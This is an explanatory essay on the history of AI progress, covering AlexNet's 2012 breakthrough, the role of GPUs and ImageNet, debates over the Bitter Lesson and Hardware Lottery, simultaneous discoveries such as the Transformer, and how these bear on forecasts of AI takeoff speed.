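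Hindsight also helped Karpathy choose which modern methods to add. He already knew that AdamW, dropout and rectified units usually work, and he knew a good learning rate for AdamW. Thousands of researchers had discovered this by trying these methods and many others that failed. His afternoon of quick improvements is therefore weak evidence of how long someone in 1989, waiting three days for each result, would have taken to find the same changes.

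## Why did deep learning succeed in 2012 and not in the 1990s?

By the mid-1990s banks were using Yann LeCun's convolutional networks to read checks, but neural networks did badly on larger and more complex images. In 2012 AlexNet, also a convolutional network, won a photograph recognition contest by a huge margin. Almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards, according to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025). Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto with a design much like LeCun's, but they had far faster chips, far more labelled photographs and some better training methods.

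### Gaming chips and fourteen million photographs

A graphics processing unit (GPU) draws the scenes in a video game by doing many small calculations at the same time. Training a neural network is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, which also breaks down into many small calculations. At first, programmers had to disguise other kinds of calculations as graphics to run them on a GPU. In 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, a system that let them write ordinary programs for its GPUs.

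When Nvidia developed CUDA, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was thinking of uses such as weather simulation and oil exploration, not neural networks, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Investors saw little demand for CUDA, and Nvidia's share price had fallen 70% by the end of 2008. CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years.

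The photographs came from ImageNet, a project that Fei-Fei Li started planning in 2006. Li had previously built a collection of 9,000 images in 101 categories, and now wanted one that covered most kinds of objects people see. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". Li planned to find pictures with an image search engine and pay students to check them, but calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do small online tasks, cut the time to about two years. About 49,000 people labelled pictures, according to MacKenzie's *AI's Scale* (2026).

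The finished collection had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. It attracted little attention when it came out in 2009, so Li set up an annual contest using a smaller version with 1,000 categories. Support vector machines, which classify examples by finding the widest gap between categories, won in 2010 and 2011 but barely improved on earlier results. Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right.

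Sutskever thought neural networks would keep improving with more data, and persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet. Krizhevsky had already written fast GPU code for convolutional networks. He trained AlexNet on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house and, according to Hsu, spent a year adjusting and retraining it.

### AlexNet's design and margin of victory

AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million weights. LeCun's 1998 network for reading documents had seven layers and 60,000 weights, so AlexNet was a thousand times larger but hardly any deeper. Krizhevsky trained it on 1.2 million photographs, going through them about 90 times. This took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, which sold for around $500 each.

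The winning AlexNet entry averaged the predictions of seven networks. Its top five guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. A single AlexNet missed 18.2% on a separate set of photographs, so most of the lead didn't depend on averaging.

The Toronto team's paper reports how much several choices reduced the error, in percentage points:

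| Choice | First guess | Top five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| A wider network on two cards, not a half-width one on one card | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Normalizing each unit's output by its neighbors' | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Overlapping the regions that the network summarizes | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Varying the colors of the training images | over 1 | not reported |
| Averaging five networks | 2.6 | 1.8 |

Each of these gains is small next to AlexNet's 11-point margin of victory. The normalization method didn't last, because a team at Oxford found two years later that it gave no benefit in deeper networks. Removing any of the network's middle layers raised AlexNet's first-guess error by about two points.

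The two best-known ingredients, rectified units and dropout, don't appear in the table because the team never reported their effect on AlexNet's final error. A small four-layer network reached a given training error six times faster with rectified units than with the older S-shaped units. If that factor also held for AlexNet, each run with the older units would have taken about a month. Dropout doubled the number of training steps, but without it the network memorized its training images. The network also memorized them without shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs, and the team wrote that leaving out these copies would have forced them to use a much smaller network.

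### Other networks on graphics cards

Several groups had trained neural networks on GPUs before AlexNet. In 2006 Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Patrice Simard ran a convolutional network about four times faster on a GPU than on an ordinary processor. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng reported a speedup of up to 70×. They trained a network with 100 million weights, more than AlexNet had, in about a day. But their network learned from unlabelled data and didn't win a contest that vision researchers cared about.

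Hinton's group used CUDA for speech recognition the same year. The results surprised Hinton, who told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards.

Dan Cireşan's group in Switzerland came closest to making the breakthrough before the Toronto team. In 2010 it succeeded with plain backpropagation on a graphics card (GPU). *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported that GPUs trained large networks more than 50 times faster than standard processors. The group then built DanNet, a convolutional network that won four image-recognition contests. Hsu thinks these results failed to change the field because the datasets were small. So by 2011 at least one other group was winning contests with the right type of network and fast enough chips, but the Toronto team was the first to enter a deep neural network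 in the ImageNet contest.

### Could anyone have trained AlexNet in the 1990s?

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates AlexNet's training compute at about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP by counting operations. A separate estimate based on training time gives 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

The fastest computer of 1997, ASCI Red at Sandia National Laboratories, cost about $55 million. It had 9,152 Pentium Pro processors, the kind found in good desktop computers at the time. Its entry in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, *ASCI Red*, lists a theoretical peak of 1,830 billion operations per second, or 0.2 billion per processor. OpenAI assumes that neural networks run at 17% of the theoretical peak on ordinary processors.

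A cheaper machine is more revealing. Aberdeen, Baxter and Edwards (2000), in *92c/MFlops/s, Ultra-Large-Scale Neural-Network Training on a PIII Cluster*, connected ordinary Pentium III computers for a total of $150,913 and trained a neural network at 163 billion operations per second. Their longest run used 3.1 × 10^16 FLOP, about a fifteenth of AlexNet's total. Dividing AlexNet's compute by each machine's speed gives the time for one training run:

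| Machine | Billion operations per second | Time for one run |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop, 1997, at 17% of peak | 0.034 | 440 years |
| Desktop, 2000, with highly tuned code | 1 | 15 years |
| $150,913 cluster, 2000 | 163 | 33 days |
| ASCI Red, 1997, at 17% of peak | 311 | 17 days |
| ASCI Red, 1997, at its speed on a standard test | 1,338 | 4 days |

A single desktop in the 1990s was far too slow to train AlexNet, but on paper the ASCI Red supercomputer could have trained it about as fast as Krizhevsky's two graphics cards did. The photographs would also have fitted on its disks. They take up about 240 gigabytes uncompressed at AlexNet's resolution, and Tech Monitor reported that the machine had 2.25 terabytes of disk space.

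The estimated times for ASCI Red are probably too short. AlexNet adjusted its weights after every 128 images, so using all 9,152 processors would have put more than 70 on each image, and they would have spent much of their time exchanging results. With one processor per image, a run would have taken more than three years. Larger batches would have helped, but nobody had worked out how to train well with very large ones. The cluster's estimate has the same problem to a lesser degree, because its speed was measured while training a different kind of network.

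So enough compute existed, but hardly any neural network researcher could have used it. ASCI Red was the first product of a government program focused on defense, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*. A well-funded laboratory could have afforded the cluster by 2000.

The number of trial runs was a tighter limit. Krizhevsky's computer could complete at most about 66 full runs in a year, one after another. The cluster would have needed six years to complete as many, even at its full speed. A researcher in 2000 could have trained AlexNet in about a month if they already knew its exact design, but finding that design would have taken years.

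Better methods could have made up for much of the missing hardware. With the 44-fold reduction in compute that EfficientNet had achieved by 2019, the cluster would have needed less than a day and a single well-programmed desktop about four months. But researchers found those methods by experimenting on much faster machines.

Labelled images were also scarce. The team that built the cluster had only 168,000, all of printed characters, and its network began to memorize them. Cireşan's group avoided this by distorting its images of digits to make more training examples, but distorting photographs can't teach a network to recognize kinds of objects that aren't in them.

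In the 1990s, finding enough photographs may have been a bigger obstacle than checking their labels. AlexNet used only about a tenth of ImageNet's photographs, so hiring students to check those labels, as Li originally planned, would have taken about two years if the time scaled with the number of photographs. Li's team got the photographs from the web with image search engines, but in the mid-1990s the web was tiny and few people owned digital cameras. A laboratory with enough money might have bought or scanned a million pictures, but almost nobody thought so many would be useful. Li recalls that before ImageNet people "did not believe in data".

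### The Bitter Lesson

AlexNet fits a pattern that the computer scientist Richard Sutton sees in most of AI's history. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that can use more compute win in the long run, "and by a large margin". Over the few years of a research project, available compute seems fixed, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. Over a slightly longer period, compute becomes much cheaper. Programs that depend on human knowledge then plateau, while those based on search or learning keep improving.

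Sutton's examples include chess, where Deep Blue's massive search beat programs built on human understanding of the game, and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat rules about words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers had designed detectors for edges and other features by hand, and AlexNet's rivals in 2012 still relied on such features. AlexNet learned its features from its training photographs.

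The lesson leaves out part of AlexNet's history. Convolution builds in human knowledge about images, since it assumes that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Sutton accepts that modern vision networks keep this assumption, but it means that researchers were choosing how much knowledge to build in, not whether to build in any. Sutton also says little about where training data comes from. Tens of thousands of people labeled AlexNet's training images, and cheaper computing alone would not have produced those labels.

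Critics also point to cases where smaller systems won. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) gives the example of Leela Chess Zero, which learned chess by playing itself on a vast scale. The developers of its rival Stockfish borrowed its deep learning methods but trained a network hundreds of times smaller. Combined with Stockfish's efficient search, this network beat Leela. The example is a good argument against assuming that the largest network always wins, but a weaker one against Sutton, because Stockfish won by combining search and learning, the two methods he recommends.

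Sara Hooker's *On the Slow Death of Scaling* makes a similar case about language models. Small models such as Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion weights, now outperform much larger ones such as BLOOM and Falcon, which have 176 and 180 billion. But the number of weights is a poor measure of compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so by the usual formula it took nearly twice as much training compute as BLOOM. It took only about a fifth as much as Falcon, though, so better methods and data must explain why it outperforms Falcon.

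LeCun objects to a stronger claim, that the field already has the right approach and only needs to scale it up. In an interview (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*), he says AI still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs". He also admits he was surprised by how well simple prediction works for text, because he had spent at least ten years trying to get a similar method to work for video. He thinks video is harder because a model can't list every possible next frame with its probability, as it can with words.

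### The Hardware Lottery

Sutton treats compute as getting cheaper for all methods. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) replies in effect that it gets cheaper only for methods that suit the available machines. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for when an idea wins because it fits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Sara Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery" gives neural networks as its main example of an idea held back for decades by unsuitable hardware and software. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by 1989, but ordinary processors were poorly suited to neural networks because they carry out instructions largely in sequence and fetch data through a narrow channel to memory. Researchers built special machines for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but these were expensive and had too few buyers. Other parallel computers of the period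 were better suited to logic programs. The main AI languages, LISP and Prolog, were also designed for logical rules, which made neural networks awkward to program.

The video game market funded the development of graphics chips, which neural networks needed. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later another team trained a network of similar size on three machines with graphics cards.

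This lucky break was worth roughly 11 years of growth in compute. Cireşan's group reported a 50-fold speedup from GPUs, and before 2012 the compute used in well-known AI results doubled about every two years, according to OpenAI. Without GPUs, a researcher with one ordinary computer might have had to wait until the early 2020s to train AlexNet as quickly. A rich company wouldn't have had to wait, as Google's cat network shows.

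Ordinary processors could train networks with multiple layers, so Hooker overstates their limits when she writes that this "simply wasn't possible." LeCun's check readers had several layers, and the cluster of 2000 used ordinary processors for the kind of multiplication that she says they handled badly. With careful programming, the processors did it well, but each one was slow for its price.

It is also hard to show that an idea won only because of its hardware. Hooker acknowledges that nobody can easily tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different machines. One of her modern examples is the capsule network, a design meant to handle rotated objects better than convolution does. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for today's neural networks. That makes it hard to test, but it isn't evidence of how good the design would have been.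 AlexNet's case is clearer, because it won on accuracy. GPUs help explain why it won in 2012, but that is no reason to think a better method lost.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence which machines companies build, partly by writing software that creates a market for them, so hardware isn't simply a matter of luck. After AlexNet, chipmakers began designing hardware for neural networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) argues that suitable hardware speeds up progress by drawing effort to methods that already work, but can also hold back methods that don't fit it. Its example is that chips and software built for Transformers may discourage work on text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word.

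### Years of neglect

By the time GPUs could train large neural networks, few people wanted to train them. According to Understanding AI, a computer science student at Princeton in 2008 got the impression from lectures and the textbook that neural networks were a "backwater", while Li's team was building ImageNet in the same building. Li herself thought neural networks were outdated. LeCun says that he, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had to revive interest in the subject, and rebranded it as "deep learning".

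Judging by the results they had, most researchers made a sensible choice in neglecting neural networks. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who worked through the earlier decline of the 1960s, says in *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* (Wenz, 2017) that research stopped then mainly because nobody knew how to train networks with several layers. In the 1990s and 2000s, other methods worked slightly better. Hinton found this depressing and thought his group lacked the right algorithms, but it "turned out it was mainly a question of scale" (quoted in MacKenzie).

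Such choices can reinforce themselves. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes how a fashionable type of model gets more follow-up research and more careful tuning than an unfashionable one, so its results improve and it looks better still. The usual tests also used small image collections, which favored methods that could do well with few examples, so researchers had little reason to build a network like AlexNet.

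OpenAI found that the compute researchers used to train AI systems roughly followed Moore's law from 1959 to 2012, and that earlier periods of disappointment with AI had little effect on it. That seems to count against neglect as a cause of delay, but the study covers only well-known results, so it can't show which experiments nobody paid for. After 2012, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, far faster than chips improved. Developers managed this by using more chips at once and spending more, which suggests that some earlier limits depended on how much people were willing to pay.

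ImageNet came out in 2009, and the GTX 580 graphics card went on sale in November 2010. AlexNet won in 2012, so neglect of neural networks can explain at most two or three years of delay after the data and chips arrived. Neglect could have caused a longer delay before that. A laboratory with a few hundred thousand dollars might have tried training a large network on a large image collection in the early 2000s, though nobody can say whether the laboratory would have found a design that worked.

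Hsu writes that veteran vision researchers doubted AlexNet's result when Krizhevsky presented it in Florence in October 2012, while LeCun called it a turning point. But LeCun recalls that companies were using convolutional networks widely within months of the surge of interest in 2013. The field had neglected neural networks for years while they were slightly worse than their rivals, and that neglect ended quickly once they were much better on a test the field respected.

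## Would the key ideas have been found without their inventors?

Dan Cireşan's group was winning image contests with convolutional networks on graphics cards a year before AlexNet, so the Toronto team that built AlexNet may only have made the breakthrough happen sooner. Sociologists have studied such nearly simultaneous discoveries for a century because they seem to show whether a discovery depends on the person who makes it.

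### What simultaneous discovery can show

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of their article, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist and doesn't depend on any one inventor. One of their examples, which Kelly (2010) quotes, is the electric railroad, which at least six people claimed to have invented. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether it wasn't inevitable once railroads and electric motors existed.

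Robert Merton, another sociologist, called such cases "multiples". If two people find the same thing independently, science would have it even if one of them had not found it. In 1961 Merton went further and argued that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that seem to have only one discoverer (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). He thought most one-time discoveries, or singletons, were multiples that someone had cut short by publishing first. Brooke explains that Merton's evidence included scientists' anxiety about being first, since people who believed they had no close rivals would have little reason to hurry.

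Failures leave few records, which weakens this argument. A discovery that only one person could have made looks the same in the historical record as one where that person narrowly beat ten others, and an idea that nobody found doesn't appear at all. Merton (1963) accepts part of this objection in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many people tried and failed, so he writes that discoveries are inevitable only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions".

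Independent discovery looks much rarer when researchers count all discoveries in a field instead of collecting famous examples. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several such counts and estimates that two teams independently reach the same result in about 2–3% of academic papers. If an abandoned idea has a 2–3% chance each year of being found by someone else, it has a 54–67% chance of remaining unfound after 20 years.

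Important ideas probably depend less on any one inventor. In structural biology, where researchers can partly predict which proteins will matter, the promising ones attract many more teams. Clancy calculates that if an idea has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, only 12% of such ideas would remain unfound after 20 years. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only in hindsight are more likely to be missed, because few people are looking for them.

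Large citation studies disagree about how common multiples are. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, examined 12,564 influential papers that had displaced an older one, meaning that later researchers tended to cite the new paper without the old. They counted papers that displaced the same predecessor as multiples. They conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions, although funding and institutions affect how and when they happen. But two papers can displace the same predecessor without containing the same idea, and the study leaves out conference papers, where most AI research appears.

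In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) looked for simultaneous discoveries among 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Huang searched for pairs of papers from the same year, with no shared authors, that later researchers had used in very similar ways. Of 483,809 such pairs, 162 passed further checks. Four of those were on the same topic, and Huang confirmed only one as a simultaneous discovery.

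Huang adapted the method from *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), in which Kim, Kojaku and Ahn checked 80 highly cited candidates and found that 34 were independent simultaneous discoveries. In another 30, the same scientists had spread one finding over several papers. Huang suggests that simultaneous discoveries are rarer in AI because researchers post drafts online so quickly. A team that might have finished the same work a few months later reads the first draft and cites it instead. Huang's search also covered only one conference over nine years, so it missed the best-known cases in AI.

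### Dated cases from AI

| Idea | Earlier work | Later work | Gap | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation for neural networks | 1981 | 1985–1986 | 4–5 years | Largely |
| Vanishing gradients | 1991 | 1994 | 3 years | Apparently |
| Variational autoencoder | December 2013 | January 2014 | 4 weeks | Yes |
| Shortcuts in very deep networks | May 2015 | December 2015 | 7 months | Disputed |
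| Scaling laws | December 2017 | January 2020 | 2 years | No |
| Reasoning models | September 2024 | January 2025 | 4 months | No |

Paul Werbos applied backpropagation to neural networks in 1981. David Parker and Yann LeCun each described a version in 1985, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published theirs in 1986. Since they all arrived at the method within about five years, none of them was necessary for its discovery. The repetition may still have been useful because, as Merton points out, scientists often overlook a published discovery, and each rediscovery gives them another chance to notice it.

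Similarly, according to Schmidhuber, another group published an analysis of vanishing gradients in 1994 with results essentially identical to those in Hochreiter's 1991 thesis.

The variational autoencoder is the clearest case. It is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and can generate new images from random lists. Training it is difficult because the network draws these numbers at random, and backpropagation can't pass through a random draw. The solution is to draw the randomness separately:

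z = μ + σ·ε

Here ε is random noise, and the network computes the average μ and the spread σ. The ordinary rules now give the gradients for μ and σ. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam posted this method on December 20, 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra at DeepMind posted essentially the same method 27 days later, too soon for them to have developed it from the first paper.

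It is harder to tell whether highway networks and ResNet were independent discoveries. A highway layer computes a weighted mixture of its input and a transformed version of that input, and learns the weights. A ResNet layer adds the two. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft described highway networks as concurrent with their own work, whereas Schmidhuber says ResNet was based on them. ResNet was published seven months after highway networks, so either account is possible. In either case, two groups had a way to train very deep networks in the same year.

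The work on scaling laws was closer to a chain of research within one community. In 2015 Dario Amodei and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu reported that their speech recognizer's error fell by about 40% with each tenfold increase in training data. In 2017 Joel Hestness and others at Baidu found power laws in translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech. Amodei had by then moved to OpenAI, where he worked with Jared Kaplan on the better-known 2020 paper. That paper added laws for compute and advice on how to allocate it, and OpenAI acted on the paper by training GPT-3. Two years passed between the 2017 and 2020 papers even though the first was public, so the delay was mostly the time it took to see how the result could be used.

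Other companies reproduced reasoning models much faster. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 without explaining its training in detail. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored 79.8% on a difficult mathematics contest, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1. Moonshot, another Chinese company, published a similar method the same week. DeepSeek also trained a version by rewarding correct answers, without worked examples from people, and its score on the contest rose from 15.6% to 71%.

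These companies already knew that the approach worked, because OpenAI had announced that results from reinforcement learning on long chains of thought kept improving with more compute. Their success therefore shows that the method was easy to copy, not that they would have found it without help. DeepSeek had published a reinforcement learning method for mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1, so it may not have been far behind. But nobody knows whether DeepSeek would have spent heavily on the idea without OpenAI's example.

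### The Transformer's ancestors

Almost every part of the Transformer existed before Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need* in June 2017:

| Part | Earlier appearance |
|---|---|
| Attention between two texts | 2014, translation (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio) |
| Adam optimizer | 2014 (Kingma and Ba) |
| Residual connections | 2015, image recognition (He and colleagues) |
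| Self-attention | 2016, reading (Cheng, Dong and Lapata) |
| Attention without a recurrent network | 2016, comparing sentences (Parikh and colleagues) |
| Layer normalization | 2016 (Ba, Kiros and Hinton) |

In the 2014 system, one recurrent network read the original sentence, and attention helped a second choose which of the sentence's words to use next. Self-attention applies the same operation within one text, so each word can draw on the others. The Google team's main step was to remove the recurrent networks and use only attention to carry information between positions.

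This required several additions. Attention ignores word order, so the team added a position signal to each word. They also ran several attention operations, or heads, side by side in each layer. With only one head, the translation score was 0.9 points lower than with the best setting.

Another addition was to divide each relevance score by √d, where d is the length of the query and key lists, which keeps the scores in a moderate range. If the lists contain random numbers with a variance of 1, the undivided score has a variance of d, so with d = 64 its typical magnitude is about 8. The exponential of 8 is roughly 3,000, so a single word would often receive nearly all the attention and the gradients would almost disappear.

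Removing the recurrent networks made the design better suited to graphics chips and let information pass between any two words in a single step. A recurrent network could need up to 49 steps in a sentence of 50 words. The extra computation needed to compare every pair of words hardly mattered in 2017, because researchers mostly translated single sentences. The larger model trained in three and a half days on eight graphics cards and scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, more than two points above the previous best.

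Other researchers were also trying to build translation networks without recurrence. DeepMind had built one in 2016. In May 2017, five weeks before the Transformer, Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Facebook published another, which combined convolution with attention, residual connections and position signals. It processed all positions in parallel during training and scored 25.2 BLEU. The smaller Transformer scored 27.3 with about a third of the training compute, so the last step, dropping convolution, was a substantial improvement.

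The timing suggests that someone else would have built the Transformer fairly soon. Layer normalization, the newest of its main parts, was only 11 months old when the Transformer appeared, and several well-funded groups wanted a translation system that made better use of their chips. But nobody is known to have built the same combination independently. Jakob Uszkoreit, who proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention, had also worked on the 2016 sentence-comparison system, so the Transformer and one of its closest precursors came from overlapping teams. Schmidhuber's fast weight programmers also show that a method related to attention could go almost unused for a quarter of a century.

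### Could another architecture have served?

If nobody had invented the Transformer, researchers might have reached similar results another way. Gundlach and colleagues measured a huge advantage for the Transformer over the LSTM, but they used a standard LSTM and deliberately left out later variants such as xLSTM, so their result doesn't rule out another route.

Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, introduced xLSTM with colleagues in 2024. It replaces the LSTM's list of memory values with a matrix that stores keys and values, and in most layers it removes the connections that forced the network to train one step at a time. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared xLSTM and Transformer models with 80 million to 7 billion weights, trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same training compute. Hochreiter worked on this study and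 co-founded a company that develops xLSTM, so a comparison by a neutral group would be stronger evidence.

State-space models, another alternative, compress the preceding text into a fixed-size summary and update it by a rule simple enough for a chip to process many steps in parallel. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained models with 8 billion weights on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Pure state-space models matched or beat the Transformer on many tasks but were worse at copying from the text and learning from examples in it. A hybrid with attention in just 7% of its layers beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points.

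In image recognition, convolutional networks, the older architecture, caught up with Transformers. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Samuel Smith and colleagues at DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images and matched the published results of vision Transformers with similar compute. Their best network reached 90.4% on ImageNet. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), Zhuang Liu and colleagues modernized a ResNet-50. A new training recipe raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%, and design changes, several of them borrowed from Transformers, raised it to 82.0%. A comparable vision Transformer scored 81.3%.

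These rivals all appeared after the Transformer. xLSTM's matrix memory closely resembles attention without softmax, and its developers could use training methods, datasets and software that others had built for Transformers. The rivals' success is good evidence that the exact 2017 architecture wasn't essential. It is weaker evidence that researchers would have found a substitute by 2020 without the Transformer, since the competitive versions for language appeared six or seven years after it. That delay may be partly because few people had a reason to look for a replacement while the Transformer kept improving.

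The language results also suggest that the hardest part to do without would have been a way to look up specific information from earlier in the text. The pure state-space models were weakest at this. Kaplan and colleagues had found the same weakness in LSTMs, which predicted the early words of a passage about as well as Transformers but stopped improving about 100 tokens into the passage.

### The case for individuals

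Merton thought great scientists were important even though different people can make the same discovery independently. In his view, other scientists would eventually find everything a genius finds, but it would take many of them.

In 2017, Noam Shazeer proposed the Transformer's multiple heads and its scaling constant, and led the work that made large mixture-of-experts models practical. He was the sole author of the papers that introduced multi-query attention in 2019 and SwiGLU, now a standard part of language models, in 2020. The SwiGLU paper offers no explanation for why the method works and credits "divine benevolence". Shazeer's record reflects unusual ability, but also the opportunity he had at Google, where he had far more computing power than most researchers. Several of his inventions were modest refinements that other people might have found by trying variants.

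Individuals may matter more for decisions than for ideas. Fei-Fei Li's decision to build ImageNet and Ilya Sutskever's push to try a large network on it both went against prevailing opinion. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, although Google had invented the Transformer and had more computing power. Huawei and the Korean company Naver announced models of similar size about a year later, after GPT-3's results had shown that such models were worth the cost. This fits Clancy's distinction, because few people will attempt an experiment that most experts don't expect to succeed, and a single determined group can greatly affect when it happens.

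Long delays before simple fixes also suggest that an advance isn't inevitable once it becomes possible. Rectified units took about 40 years to come into wide use, and 24 years passed between Hochreiter's analysis and ResNet's residual connections. Such gaps are common in other technologies. Brian Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, says the ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, had existed for decades before Charles Townes thought of combining them.

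Sutskever now argues that AI is again limited by ideas. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that another age of research would follow, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). He wants models that learn from far fewer examples, as people do. The Decoder (2025) reports that he has ideas about how to do this but feels he can't discuss them openly. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing.

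Sutskever also pointed out that AlexNet was trained on only two graphics cards and the Transformer on no more than 64, so testing a new idea doesn't require the largest computer. This is a fair reading of those two cases, but reasoning models and scaling laws depended on much larger experiments. He has a stake in the argument too, since his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion and can't outspend the biggest developers. And scaling still works, since the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen unusually fast since early 2026.

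Even if Sutskever is right that ideas are scarce, that doesn't make particular people irreplaceable, because many groups can find an idea if a small experiment can test it. Secrecy could make independent discoveries of the same idea more or less common. Companies that don't publish will probably repeat one another's work more often, producing duplicate discoveries that outsiders can't see. But isolated groups can also develop different expertise. Clancy describes how Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialties during the Cold War, and how one American found that Soviet colleagues had the tools for a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years.

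### An inevitable idea with an uncertain date

An idea can be almost certain to appear and still depend on one person for when it appears. Suppose the chance that someone else finds it is p each year. The chance that it is still missing after n years is

(1 − p)^n

If other researchers have a 10% chance of finding an idea in any given year (p = 10%), they have an 88% chance of finding it within 20 years but only a 27% chance within three. Its inventor was therefore replaceable in the long run but probably brought the idea forward by several years. If p is 50%, the chance within three years is 88%, so the inventor hardly mattered.

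The variational autoencoder belongs near the top of this range, since its second discovery came four weeks after the first. The Transformer probably had a high p as well. Its parts already existed and a close rival had been published, so a delay of one to three years seems more likely than a decade, although this is a judgment. The chance of finding it would also have risen as experiments grew larger. Residual connections had a much lower p for most of their history, because hardly anyone was trying to train networks with a hundred layers.

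Short delays can matter if they accumulate. A commenter on *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries*, a LessWrong discussion about discoveries that nobody else was close to making, imagines removing the first person to make each important discovery. If each discovery then came a couple of years late, the world would remain several years behind in everything. The total delay would be longer if each discovery depended on the one before it, as the Transformer depended on residual connections.

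If a key idea in AI had come later, hardware growth would have made up part of the lost time. The compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, so if the Transformer had arrived in 2020 instead of 2017, its inventors could have tested it with roughly 70 times as much compute. They would have skipped several years of work on small models.

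## What does the answer mean for forecasts of AI progress?

If most past gains came from a few rare insights, another could arrive at any time and upset a forecast that extends past trends. If they came from many small steps, the trends should be a better guide. Forecasters argued about this long before language models became useful. The argument has changed now that AI systems do part of the research themselves.

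### Sharp jumps or small steps

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated the future of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies the dangers of advanced AI. Scott Alexander recounts the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies and building on earlier advances. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights might let one project's system start improving itself and leave everyone else behind.

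In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson argues that powerful insights into architecture are rare. He says research finds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and that most AI researchers spend their time collecting and applying small insights. He adds that science required enough people who communicated with one another, not a change in the human brain, and that earlier attempts were probably too small to succeed.

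The history of language models partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Two changes account for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, which seems closer to Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky has since said that general abilities needed much less architectural complexity than he expected and grew very quickly with more compute. But those abilities appeared without any system rewriting itself, and many companies had them within a few years of one another. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in many small ways, which is closer to Hanson's view.

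Paul Christiano, who analyzed progress in chess programs, also expects mostly gradual change. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that does something extremely well, somebody will have built one that does it slightly worse, because many people are looking for useful systems and even a mediocre one is worth money. He thinks this pattern gets stronger as more people search an area for improvements, since they will already have found the easy ones.

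A major new idea need not cause a jump in performance. The Transformer was a large advance, but in 2017 it beat the previous best translation system by only about two points. Most of its advantage over the LSTM appeared later, as companies trained larger models. Someone tracking only performance would have seen a fairly smooth curve.

AlexNet fits Christiano's view less well, since it won the ImageNet contest by a huge margin. It did have weaker precursors, as Cireşan's group had already won smaller contests with similar networks, but most vision researchers took little notice of those results. Precursors help only forecasters who can tell which of many minor results will matter.

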